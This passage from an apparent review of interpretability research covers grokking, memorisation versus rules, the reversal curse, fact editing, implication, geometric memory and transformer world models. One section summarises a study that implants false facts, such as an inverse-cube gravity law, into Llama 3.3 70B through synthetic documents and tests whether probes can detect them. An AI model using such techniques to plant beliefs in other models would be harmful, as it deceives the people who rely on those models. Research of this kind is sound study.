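The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally high scores with smaller weights. Suppose the right answer needs a score of 10, made up of g from the general circuit and m from the memorising one, and that the penalties are g² and 4m². The total penalty is smallest, at 80, when g = 8 and m = 2. It would be 100 with the general circuit alone and 400 with the memorising one alone.

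In this example, the memorising circuit shrinks but survives. The penalties are squares because we assumed that doubling a circuit's weights doubles its output. If the output passes through two layers of weights, doubling all of them quadruples the output, and the penalties become proportional to g and 4m. The total penalty is then lowest when the memorising circuit disappears altogether. Varma and colleagues showed in a simplified model that either outcome is possible.

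Efficiency explains why a network eventually relies on the general rule, but not why it does so late in training. To reproduce this delay in a simulation, Varma and colleagues also had to make the general circuit slower to learn. Without that change, accuracy on new cases improved from the start. When they instead made the general circuit less efficient, the network never came to rely on the rule. They could not explain why general circuits are slower to learn in real networks.

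### Making a network forget a rule

A circuit that implements a general rule for addition doesn't need to change when the training set grows, but a memorising circuit has to store every new example. The general circuit should therefore be more efficient for large training sets and the memorising circuit for very small ones, with a critical size at which they are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113.

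They first trained networks that contained only one kind of circuit. For pure memorisation, they used random answers. For the pure rule, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the strength of the network's scores came from the circle method. As predicted, memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score when there were more examples, while the size of the weights in rule-following networks did not depend on the number of examples. Results varied considerably between networks with different random starting weights.

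Varma and colleagues also made a more surprising prediction, that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. They took networks that had learned the rule from all possible sums and continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The subset contained no new sums and the rule still answered all of them correctly, but memorising so few sums required smaller weights than applying the rule.

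The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the size at which this happened. The theory also predicts this, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same proportion. The researchers found similar results on several other tasks.

They also looked for networks that would settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums, such as 83%. This is weaker support for the theory, because the theory allowed such mixtures but did not require them, and because the researchers suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

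The theory's main gap is that it does not fully explain why grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, although the networks in Nanda and colleagues' experiments generalised only with some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have a similar preference even without weight decay. The size of the starting weights also matters. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace grokking to a mismatch in how training and test losses depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this explanation to produce grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and to eliminate it in arithmetic.

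### A shorter description

We can also measure concentration by the length of the shortest description of what a network has learned. A list of the training answers in Nanda and colleagues' experiment has about 3,830 entries. Each entry takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits, so the list takes about 26,000 bits. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder is only a line or two long, however many sums it covers.

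We would therefore expect a network's complexity to rise while it memorises and fall when it replaces the memorised answers with a rule. Beckmann and Queloz, citing DeMoss and colleagues (2024), report that complexity typically falls when a network suddenly starts to generalise.

A short description can refer to many components. "These 433 neurons follow five waves" is much shorter than 433 unrelated lists of responses, but it covers just as many neurons. When a network learns a rule, its neurons' responses may become more regular without any drop in the number of neurons involved.

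### A rule with exceptions

In modular addition, a network loses nothing by dropping its memorised answers, because the rule supplies them all. Most knowledge doesn't follow rules so completely. An English speaker needs the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" but also has to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed mathematically when one network can both learn a rule and memorise exceptions.

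In their model, each training input is a list of d random numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. For most inputs, a fixed rule sets the label by multiplying each number by a hidden weight, adding up the results and taking the sign. For a fraction ε of the inputs, called facts, a coin flip sets the label. Nothing in the training data marks which inputs are facts. The network has to return the right label for every fact and apply the rule to new inputs.

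A simple linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. Even if it found the hidden weights exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because the coin flips have nothing to do with the rule. It can fit more of the facts by moving away from the hidden weights, but then it makes more mistakes on new inputs.

Farné and colleagues compared this with kernel methods, which behave like extremely wide networks whose first layer is random and fixed. A kernel method labels an input by a weighted vote of the training examples, in which similar examples count for more. If ρ is the overlap between two inputs, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the simplest similarity function in their analysis is:

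K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

For two different random inputs of 10,000 numbers each, the overlap ρ is typically about 0.01 in size, so ρ² is about 0.0001. An input's overlap with itself is 1. The ρ² term therefore lets the method correct its answer for one training example with almost no effect on any other input, as storing a fact requires. To learn the rule, the method must combine weak evidence from all the examples, which the ρ term allows.

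Their main result, for a method that minimises squared error, is that both tasks succeed together when the two terms are in the right proportion:

μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

At this ratio, the method recalls every fact and applies the rule as accurately as it can at any ratio, with or without a penalty on large weights. The ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 1.45 when 20% are, regardless of the number of training examples. If μ⋆ is too large, the method learns the rule less well. If it is too small, the method needs the penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, but the penalty makes it forget some facts. This penalty, known as weight decay, is harmless in modular addition because the memorised answers are redundant, but here it erases facts that the rule can't reproduce.

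In one example with 10% facts, the method's lowest error on new inputs was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best mathematically possible rule-learner. The method falls further behind as the data grows, because quadrupling the number of examples eventually halves its error but cuts the ideal learner's to a quarter. Nobody knows whether a network that also trains its first layer could reduce its error as quickly as the ideal learner and still remember the facts.

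In the wide random networks that correspond to these methods, the ratio depends on the function that each neuron applies. The usual function, which turns negative values into zero, gives 0.36. A smooth S-shaped function gives only 0.09, and with it the method could not store the facts and learn the rule well at the same time. The near-linear part of each neuron's response serves the rule and the rest serves the facts. Because the same neurons serve both, removing neurons one by one would not separate the rule from the facts.

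Farné and colleagues then tried real photographs. Networks had to tell cats from dogs and also memorise random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. After training, the researchers froze everything but the last layer and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With a random first layer, the version that best classified new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong, whereas the best version of a trained four-layer network still got them all right. The experiment does not show how training achieves this or whether the extra layers are responsible.

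### Many skills at once

None of these experiments used a language model trained on ordinary text, and there are reasons to doubt that such a model would show one dramatic jump. The delay vanished with enough data in the experiments by Power and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues, and language models train on enormous amounts of text. The model that Ghosal and colleagues trained on repeated stories showed no delay either.

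Varma and colleagues add that a sharp jump requires two well-separated groups of circuits. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these circuits probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop.

Individual skills might still switch from memorised to general answers without a visible jump in the model's average accuracy. If a model had 1,000 skills and each went from 0% to 100% accuracy at a different moment, the average would rise in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. To detect such switches, researchers would have to follow each skill separately and check at every stage whether the model's right answers depended on having seen those cases in training.

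A large model may also never learn a single rule for a skill. To add 36 and 59, for example, it could use one shortcut that gets the last digit from 6 and 9, and another that places the total in the nineties. Together they give 95. Each shortcut works for many sums the model has never seen, so the model is generalising, but neither shortcut is a method of addition. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models use shortcuts like these alongside more rule-like circuits.

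Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, suspects that neural networks in general often divide a competence among many fragments, each reliable in its own area, instead of relying on a few reusable principles. He trained a network with 697 weights to reproduce a smooth, hilly surface, and it learned a patchwork of flat pieces that fit together closely. His argument is philosophical, with small illustrations, and he leaves language models for separate treatment. The flat pieces also don't correspond to separate parts of the network, since one neuron can help shape many of them.

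Ablation could help distinguish a set of arithmetic shortcuts from a single rule. In the circle method, every frequency contributes to every sum, so removing one should weaken all the answers. If a model relies on shortcuts, removing one should cause a recognisable kind of error, such as wrong last digits, and leave the rest of the answer intact. After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 answered 220 instead of 260, with only the middle digit wrong. That would fit the loss of one of several shortcuts, but a single sum is far too little evidence. If large models do add using shortcuts, their whole skill at addition may not be as compact as five frequencies, whatever unit is used to describe it.

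## Are the facts a network has learned connected to one another?

A network that has learned the rule for addition can answer sums that were not in its training data, but no rule gives the city where a particular person lives. A network can still use facts like this to answer new questions if it combines them. Suppose a model can already state that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, and further training teaches it that John Doe lives in Tokyo. If its knowledge is connected, it should now answer "Japanese" when asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. Language models pass some tests of this kind and fail others that look easier, such as stating a single fact in reverse.

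### One cause behind many answers

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to tell whether a network has knowledge of a rule or merely behaves as if it did. Many questions have answers that depend on the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. A network could answer each one through a separate process, or a single internal mechanism could help cause all the answers. Davies called the second arrangement causal systematicity. The two networks may behave identically, but an intervention can distinguish them, because changing a shared mechanism changes every answer while changing a separate process changes only one.

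Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would not meet this condition, because nothing in the input would reliably trigger the shared mechanism. The pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from the pattern in "drinking coffee", so the two phrases might set off different processes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that the patterns don't have to be identical, because language models represent similar words by nearby vectors, which can pass through the same mechanism. As evidence that some models meet this weaker condition, she cites ROME edits, which usually carried over to other wordings of the edited statement and left most other facts unchanged.

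Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits did not carry over perfectly, and Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at many layers, so causal tracing may not find the shared mechanism. Davies's condition always applies to a chosen group of questions, and here the group is mostly rewordings, so the evidence also covers only part of what connected knowledge requires.

### Facts that stay apart

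Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the best-known sign of isolated facts, the reversal curse, in 2023. They fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on a small set of invented statements that gave a person's name and then a description, such as the composer of a certain piece. When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. In a test of real facts, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

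The models could reverse a statement that appeared in their prompt, so the difficulty comes from how training stores facts. A linear associative memory, the idea behind ROME, has the same limitation. Suppose a key k of length 1 stands for the Space Needle and v for Seattle. The matrix vkᵀ stores the link, because multiplying it by k gives v. But multiplying it by v gives (k·v)v, a multiple of v, so the matrix can't return k unless training adds a separate term for the opposite direction.

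Two other projects from 2023 tested whether editing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it. In RippleEdits, Roi Cohen and colleagues collected 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. For instance, if an edit gives someone a new brother, the brother's list of siblings should change too. The editing methods they tested often failed to make such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

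Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a set of questions that each combine two or more facts, including at least one edited fact. Before editing, GPT-J answered about 43% of the combined questions correctly. After MEMIT edits, it could state about 97% of the new facts but answered only about 8% of the questions that depended on them.

Fine-tuning, like editing, can produce isolated facts. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned models on two kinds of text about the same invented countries, cities and animals. One kind stated each fact plainly in ten ways, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other only referred to the fact indirectly. For example, a passage might give three cities the colours red, green and blue and then say the capital of Andoria is green. The capital's name appears alongside "Andoria" no more often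 than the other cities' names do, so a model cannot predict the colour just by learning which names occur together.

The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA 3 8B on questions about these facts, after five solved examples in each prompt.

| Training text | Direct question | Reverse question | Multiple choice | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 100% | 52.5% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
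| Indirect references | 100% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

After training on plain statements, the model gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". It had learned that the words go together, but little about how they are related. The 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 3 did no better on two-step questions after the same training. Testing with direct questions alone would not have revealed the problem, because training on either kind of text led to perfect scores on them.

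Both limitations still appeared in research from 2025. Google researchers found it important to include every link in both directions when they trained transformers to memorise a network of links. In another experiment, the editing method AlphaEdit mostly failed to make a 70-billion-weight model use an edited fact in related tasks. These results come from open models and small ones trained for the purpose, so they don't show how isolated facts are in the strongest systems of 2026. Ordinary questioning of those systems would also be misleading if they write out their reasoning, because once a model has written "John Doe lives in Tokyo", it can use that fact as if it had been in the prompt.

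### Facts that join up

In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues found that models can infer a fact that appears in none of their training documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on documents that each gave the distance between an unknown city, labelled only with a number, and a known city. The model could then identify the unknown city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning.

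No single document contained enough information to locate the unknown city. Its distance from one known city places it on a circle around that city. The distance from a second known city typically leaves two possible locations, and the distance from a third rules one of them out. The model therefore had to combine information from several documents with what it already stored about the map. Treutlein and colleagues also found this kind of inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was complicated.

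In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two facts to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas, which helped activate features that favoured the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the intermediate step helped produce the answer. The trace showed that the model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

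Facts learned by pure repetition may be the most isolated, and *Physics of Language Models* (2023) supports this. It describes a model that memorised a large set of biographies with over 99% accuracy and then trained on questions about half of the people. Its accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero, even after 1,350 exposures to each person. Varying the text of the biographies made the facts much easier to retrieve.

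Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, obtained a very different result. They made models memorise pairs of invented names, such as a person and that person's mother, joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned them on ordinary questions about some of the pairs. After fine-tuning on 50 pairs with one wording of the question, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 76% accuracy across other wordings. It also answered in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, though the fine-tuning questions were only in English.

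More thorough memorisation helped. In a test with 100 invented authors, accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning rose from 35% with three passes through the pairs to 98% with 20. A single pair was enough to teach the model what the meaningless token meant. After 20 passes through all the pairs, followed by repeated training on one question about one author, the model correctly answered every question in that wording and 76% of those in other wordings.

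In Davies's terms, the token seems to act as a common cause of a hundred answers, since giving it a meaning through one pair makes the other 99 available. But most of these tests check whether a network can retrieve a stored fact when asked for it in a new way, which is a weaker kind of connection than combining that fact with others. Wu and colleagues have evidence that deeper memorisation also helps with reasoning, but they call it preliminary.

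*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) may explain why the two studies disagree. In its theory, fine-tuning needs to cover enough of the relation templates through which training stored the facts, but it doesn't need to revisit every fact. Retrieval becomes easier as the number of fine-tuning examples, Ñ, and the number of templates per fact, K, increase, and harder as the total number of templates, |R|, increases. When Ñ × K is only about as large as |R|, facts can remain stored but inaccessible.

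For example, 20 fine-tuning facts with five templates each can cover at most 100 templates, so if training used 1,000, at least 900 remain uncovered. Wu and colleagues gave all the facts about one relation the same token, so a single example could cover them all. However, the theory concerns a simplified one-layer transformer, and the two studies also differed in other ways. One difference is that Wu and colleagues started from models that already had a general command of language.

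### Why the layer matters

A model can store both facts needed for a two-step question and still be unable to combine them, because it runs its layers in a fixed order. Consider the prompt "The people from the city in which John Doe lives speak". In an eight-layer network, the answer might develop as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 4, MLP layers at the token "Doe" retrieve Tokyo and add it to the residual stream.
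2. In layer 5, an attention head copies Tokyo to the last token of the prompt.
3. In layers 6 to 8, the network looks up the language of Tokyo and adds "Japanese" to the stream.

Now suppose the network stores the language of Tokyo only in layer 3. It can still complete "The people of Tokyo speak", because "Tokyo" is in the input from the start. In the longer prompt, Tokyo reaches the last token at layer 5, after layer 3 has already run. The network would then either need another copy of the fact in a later layer or have to write out "Tokyo" first, because every new token starts again at layer 1.

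In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues found this pattern in eight-layer transformers trained on invented facts and on two-step conclusions from some of those facts. The networks learned to answer new two-step questions only after a long delay, as in grokking. The lower layers worked out the intermediate item, and the upper layers looked up the fact about it.

The networks could state facts that had appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-step conclusion, but could not combine them. The second lookup took place in the upper layers, and nothing in training had led the networks to store copies of these facts there. Making the lower and upper layers use the same weights improved the results, as we would expect if the missing copies were the problem.

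Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, studied the same issue in OLMo 7B, a model trained on ordinary text. They call the parts that make an implication available extractive structures. Informative components store the new fact in their changed weights. Upstream components supply the input that retrieves it, and downstream components turn what comes out into the answer. To score a component C as informative, they put only its new weights into the old model:

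informative score = R(old model with C's new weights) − R(old model)

R measures how well the model answers, for example by the log-probability of the right answer. The other two groups were scored in similar ways. An upstream component should matter more once later layers have their new weights, and a downstream component should help more once its input contains the new fact.

The model was taught two kinds of new fact about 20 real cities. Some linked an invented person, such as John Doe, to a city, and the two-step question asked for the language of that person's city. Others linked a city to an invented person, and the question asked who was linked to the city with a given landmark. The first kind of fact is needed early in the computation, and the second only after the model has worked out which city has the landmark.

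To test whether it matters where facts are stored, Feng and colleagues kept some layers at their original weights during fine-tuning, so that the model had to store the new facts in the other layers. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the candidates. A rank of 0 is best, and guessing among 20 candidates would average 9.5.

| Layers that could not change | Person's city | Language of person's city | Person linked to city | Person linked to landmark's city |
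|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two-thirds | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last third | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

The model learned every fact perfectly wherever it had to store them, but it could use a fact in a two-step question only if that fact was stored in a suitable place. Forcing the facts about who is linked to each city into the last third of the network even improved the answers to questions about landmarks, from 1.80 to 0.50. An edit in the wrong layer may therefore change the direct answer but not the answers it implies.

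One result does not fully fit this account. When Zhang and colleagues reset groups of layers to their original weights, the facts their models could use in reasoning depended mainly on the first third of the layers, but Feng and colleagues found that some facts have to be in the last third. The two studies used different training texts, so models may learn more than one way to make facts usable.

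### Learning how to use a fact

Ordinary training provides no information about where in the network a fact will be needed later. Feng and colleagues propose that training instead adjusts the rest of the network to wherever the fact is stored. If a model has already learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on text saying that people in his city speak Japanese, training can strengthen the components that derive the second fact from the first. The same components may then work for facts about other people.

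This predicts that the order of the training data should matter. To test it, Feng and colleagues invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If someone "dax" Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then that person "wug" the tiger. They trained OLMo on 80 facts about people and cities and the 80 implied facts about animals. They then taught it the cities of 20 new people and asked which animal each person "wug".

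The model could infer the new animals if it had learned the facts about cities first or had seen both kinds of fact mixed together, but not if all the facts about animals had come first. It had memorised the training facts in every case, so two models can memorise the same facts and still differ in whether they can use a new one.

Feng and colleagues also tried to transfer the ability to infer animals without transferring the animals themselves. Call the original set of facts about cities F. They trained one model on F alone and another on F followed by its implications, then subtracted the first model's weights from the second's. The difference should contain the machinery for inferring animals. They added it to a third model, trained on a set F′ that assigned the same people to different cities:

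W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F+implications − W_F)

The third model should now give the animals implied by F if the difference mainly contained memorised animals, or those implied by F′ if it contained a general way to get from cities to animals. The average rank of the F′ animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13, and that of the F animals from 8.55 to 3.30. The difference therefore transferred mostly the general ability, along with some memorised answers.

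For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the implications without first teaching it the facts in F, and transferred the resulting change in weights. Results improved to 0.43 for the F animals, but only to 8.38 for the F′ animals. Without those facts, the model had just memorised the animals.

### A map made from its roads

In all these cases, the network reaches an implied fact by following one stored link after another. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes another possibility. A network that memorises the links of a graph can arrange the items so that their positions reflect the shape of the whole graph, including the distance between items that never occurred together in training.

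Let Φ(u) be the vector for item u. In the usual picture, called associative memory, these vectors are random or at right angles to each other, and a separate matrix W stores the links:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all links (a, b)

The score is high only if training included a link between u and v. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves carry the information:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v)

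Suppose that two branches grow from a root, one through A1 and A2 to A3 and the other through B1 and B2 to B3. We give each item a single number so that linked items get similar numbers. To do this, we minimise the sum of the squared differences across the six links, while requiring the numbers to add up to zero and keeping the sum of their squares fixed so that they can't all shrink to zero. The solution, up to its scale and sign, is:

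| Item | A3 | A2 | A1 | Root | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

To travel from the root to A3 using associative memory, we must look up A3's neighbour, then that item's neighbour, and so on back to the root before we know which branch to take. With geometric memory, we compare A3's position with those of the two possible first steps, A1 and B1. The product is 0.42 for A1 and −0.42 for B1, so we take the A branch, even though no link joins A3 to A1.

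Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave transformers a much larger version of this task. The models memorised a graph with many long branches and learned the full paths to some of the end points. They then had to produce the paths to other end points. The first step is hardest, because the model has to choose among all the branches. Similar models fail at this task even on small graphs when the graph is in the prompt, but these models had memorised the graph in their weights and succeeded even on very large ones. The same held for Mamba, which has a different architecture.

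It is unclear why training produces this geometry rather than a lookup table. The geometry appears even when the model trains only on the links, so it does not depend on practising routes. It also appears when the model has enough room for a lookup table, even though the geometry is harder to find. The geometry does not necessarily save space either. In the small example, the lookup table contains six links and the geometric version needs seven numbers.

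The best clue comes from Node2Vec, a simpler model that has only the items' vectors and no layers that could store a separate table. Its training favours broad patterns like the one in our example, in which values change slowly from one item to the next. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this bias comes from minimising the ordinary prediction error, without any extra pressure towards simplicity. They have not shown that this also explains the geometry in transformers, which is less pronounced.

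Geometric memory is also less exact than a lookup table. In the example, the product of A1 and A3 is 0.42, but the product of A1 and its neighbour A2 is only 0.34. If we used these products to recall links, we would wrongly link A1 to A3. Using more numbers per item would reduce such errors. However, Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that geometric storage could lead models to invent associations and could make individual facts harder to edit or remove, since moving one item changes its relation to all the others.

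The evidence for geometric memory comes from artificial graphs, but a recent study of language models also connects how facts are arranged with how models can use them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model to infer new ones, from "inert" facts, which it can only recall. In one example, the model learns to associate Paris with a crab and is then tested on whether it gives the same answer for Munich. Facts that a linear probe could read before fine-tuning were more likely to support such inferences. This linear readability predicted generalisation better than recall did, and remained a useful predictor after controlling for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject appeared.

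### How deeply an implanted fact goes

If a fact's connections to other facts depend on how it enters the weights, editing a few layers should produce more isolated facts than training on varied text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

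They used AlphaEdit to edit the weights directly. For training on text, they generated 40,000 documents per fact, such as news articles and textbook chapters, all set in a world where the fact was true. They fine-tuned the model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried stating the fact in a persuasive prompt, without changing the weights. They then used three kinds of test to measure "belief depth", their term for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training.

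Generality tests measured whether an implanted fact affected the model's answers to related questions. After the researchers implanted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how fast ovens wear out, which depends on their temperature. In robustness tests, they asked the model to answer from first principles, find errors in a text that stated the fact, or defend the fact against another model. In tests of internal representation, they used probes to see whether the model represented the implanted fact like a true statement or a false one.

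| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually good | Poor | Resembles true facts on a standard probe, but a stricter probe can tell them apart |
| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Training on documents | Usually good | Usually good | Resembles true facts on a standard probe; a stricter probe misses only the most plausible ones |

The prompt made the model use the false fact in related tasks as successfully as training on documents did, but the effect faded when the researchers challenged the model, so one test is not enough. Training on documents produced facts that were connected to related questions and stable. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of additional reasoning did not consistently weaken these facts.

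For the stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, then looked for a single direction that separated false facts from true ones, including facts the probe had not been trained on. The probe identified most of the implanted false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about conceivable earlier events. The probe may be detecting some peculiarity of the artificial documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so its success doesn't prove that the model treats a fact as false.

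The comparison mixes the effect of where the weights changed with the effect of the training text. AlphaEdit received a list of single-sentence claims, while the other method received thousands of documents that described the consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents produced much better generalisation than paraphrases of the same description, so the training text accounts for at least part of the advantage. A fairer comparison would train on the same documents but update only the layers that AlphaEdit changes.

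Even training on documents produced uneven results when a claim conflicted with much of what the model had already learned. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

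## Does the network hold a model of its world or a collection of separate rules?

Llama 3.3 70B may have applied the false law of gravity unevenly because it has no single account of gravity, only separate rules for separate kinds of task. Researchers disagree about how often this is true of neural networks. One hypothesis is that a network internally represents the state of its domain, such as the positions of the pieces in a game, and uses that representation to work out its answers. Another is that it has a large collection of rules that each work in some situations, and nothing inside it corresponds to the domain as a whole.

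A network that holds a model of its world and one that holds a collection of separate rules can both answer familiar questions correctly. In *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) therefore base their definition of a world model on what happens inside the network. They point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game.

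### A formal test

Suppose the world is in some condition w, and the network receives only an observation of it, x. The network's early layers, f₁, turn x into activations z, and its later layers, f₂, turn those into an output y:

z = f₁(x), y = f₂(z)

The activations contain a world model if a simple function g can recover from them a simplified description of the world, φ(w):

g(z) = φ(w)

"Simple" usually means linear, so g is a linear probe. Without this limit, g could be complicated enough to do all the work itself. The network uses the world model if some aspect of its output, h(y), depends on the activations only through that description:

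h(y) = φ₂(g(z))

Here φ₂ can be any function from the description to that aspect of the output. In mathematical terms, this part of the network's behaviour factors through the state. Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately.

A counter starts on the first of five squares and moves one square left or right at a time. A network reads the moves so far and predicts a legal next move. If a linear probe can read the counter's position from the network's activations, the network seems to have a model of the board. Li and colleagues would not call this world model "learned" if the input represented a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1, because the position would then be 1 plus the sum of the inputs, and a probe could read it directly from them. They also would not call it "emergent" if the network were trained to output the position, since that task would force the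 network to represent it.

A probe can decode information that later layers don't use, so even a learned, emergent state may not affect the output. To test whether the position does, we can change the activations so that the probe decodes square 5. If the network uses the position, it should then stop predicting a move to the right, because there is no square to the right of square 5.

This definition covers the state of the world but not whether the network can work out how an action would change it. It also allows for local world models, which work only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect these are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

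### A board inside a list of moves

The best-known test case is Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over any opposing discs trapped between their own. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Probes could still read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes were enough if they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board, even if no real game could have reached it.

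Other researchers replied in 2024 that the network's computations looked more like a "bag of heuristics" than a coherent model. A heuristic here is a rule that considers only part of the situation. For example, a rule might cover just three squares in a row. If you play on the first while your opponent holds the second and you hold the third, the second becomes yours. Li and colleagues accept that the Othello network combines a model of the board with brittle rules of thumb.

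The two findings are compatible. The definition requires a state that the later layers use, but the early layers can compute it in any way. Many local rules could each update a few squares and together produce a board that determines the next move. Such a board would probably be least reliable in unusual positions that the rules do not cover.

### Routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer can learn a street map from lists of directions. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and the compass direction of each move between them. They trained one model on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

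All three models almost always predicted a legal next move, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. But legal moves can be weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random has no information about the board, yet it will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

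They therefore added two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the continuations the model accepts differ in the right way when the intersections or destinations differ. A perfect score on either test is 1.

| Training routes | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
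|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also forced the models to take detours. Changing one move in ten made more than 90% of the routes from the first two models invalid. The random-walk model did much better, but only about half of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its moves with the legal move it gave the lowest probability.

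Finally, they drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that could exist only as flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

Their tests also distinguished between two Othello models that had performed equally well on older tests. The model trained on artificial games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when different openings led to the same board. It also broke down as soon as the researchers forced it to play moves it had not chosen.

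### The map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. They then identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the direction that best matched the residual stream. At layer 18, this was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections.

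To test whether the model uses these directions, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the residual stream and added the second's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the second intersection. When they used the directions of random intersections instead, it did so in 8% of cases.

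A map also has to show which intersections each street connects. The researchers inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a move, and looked for the intersection whose direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained probes to predict where each move would lead, and the probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections not seen in training.

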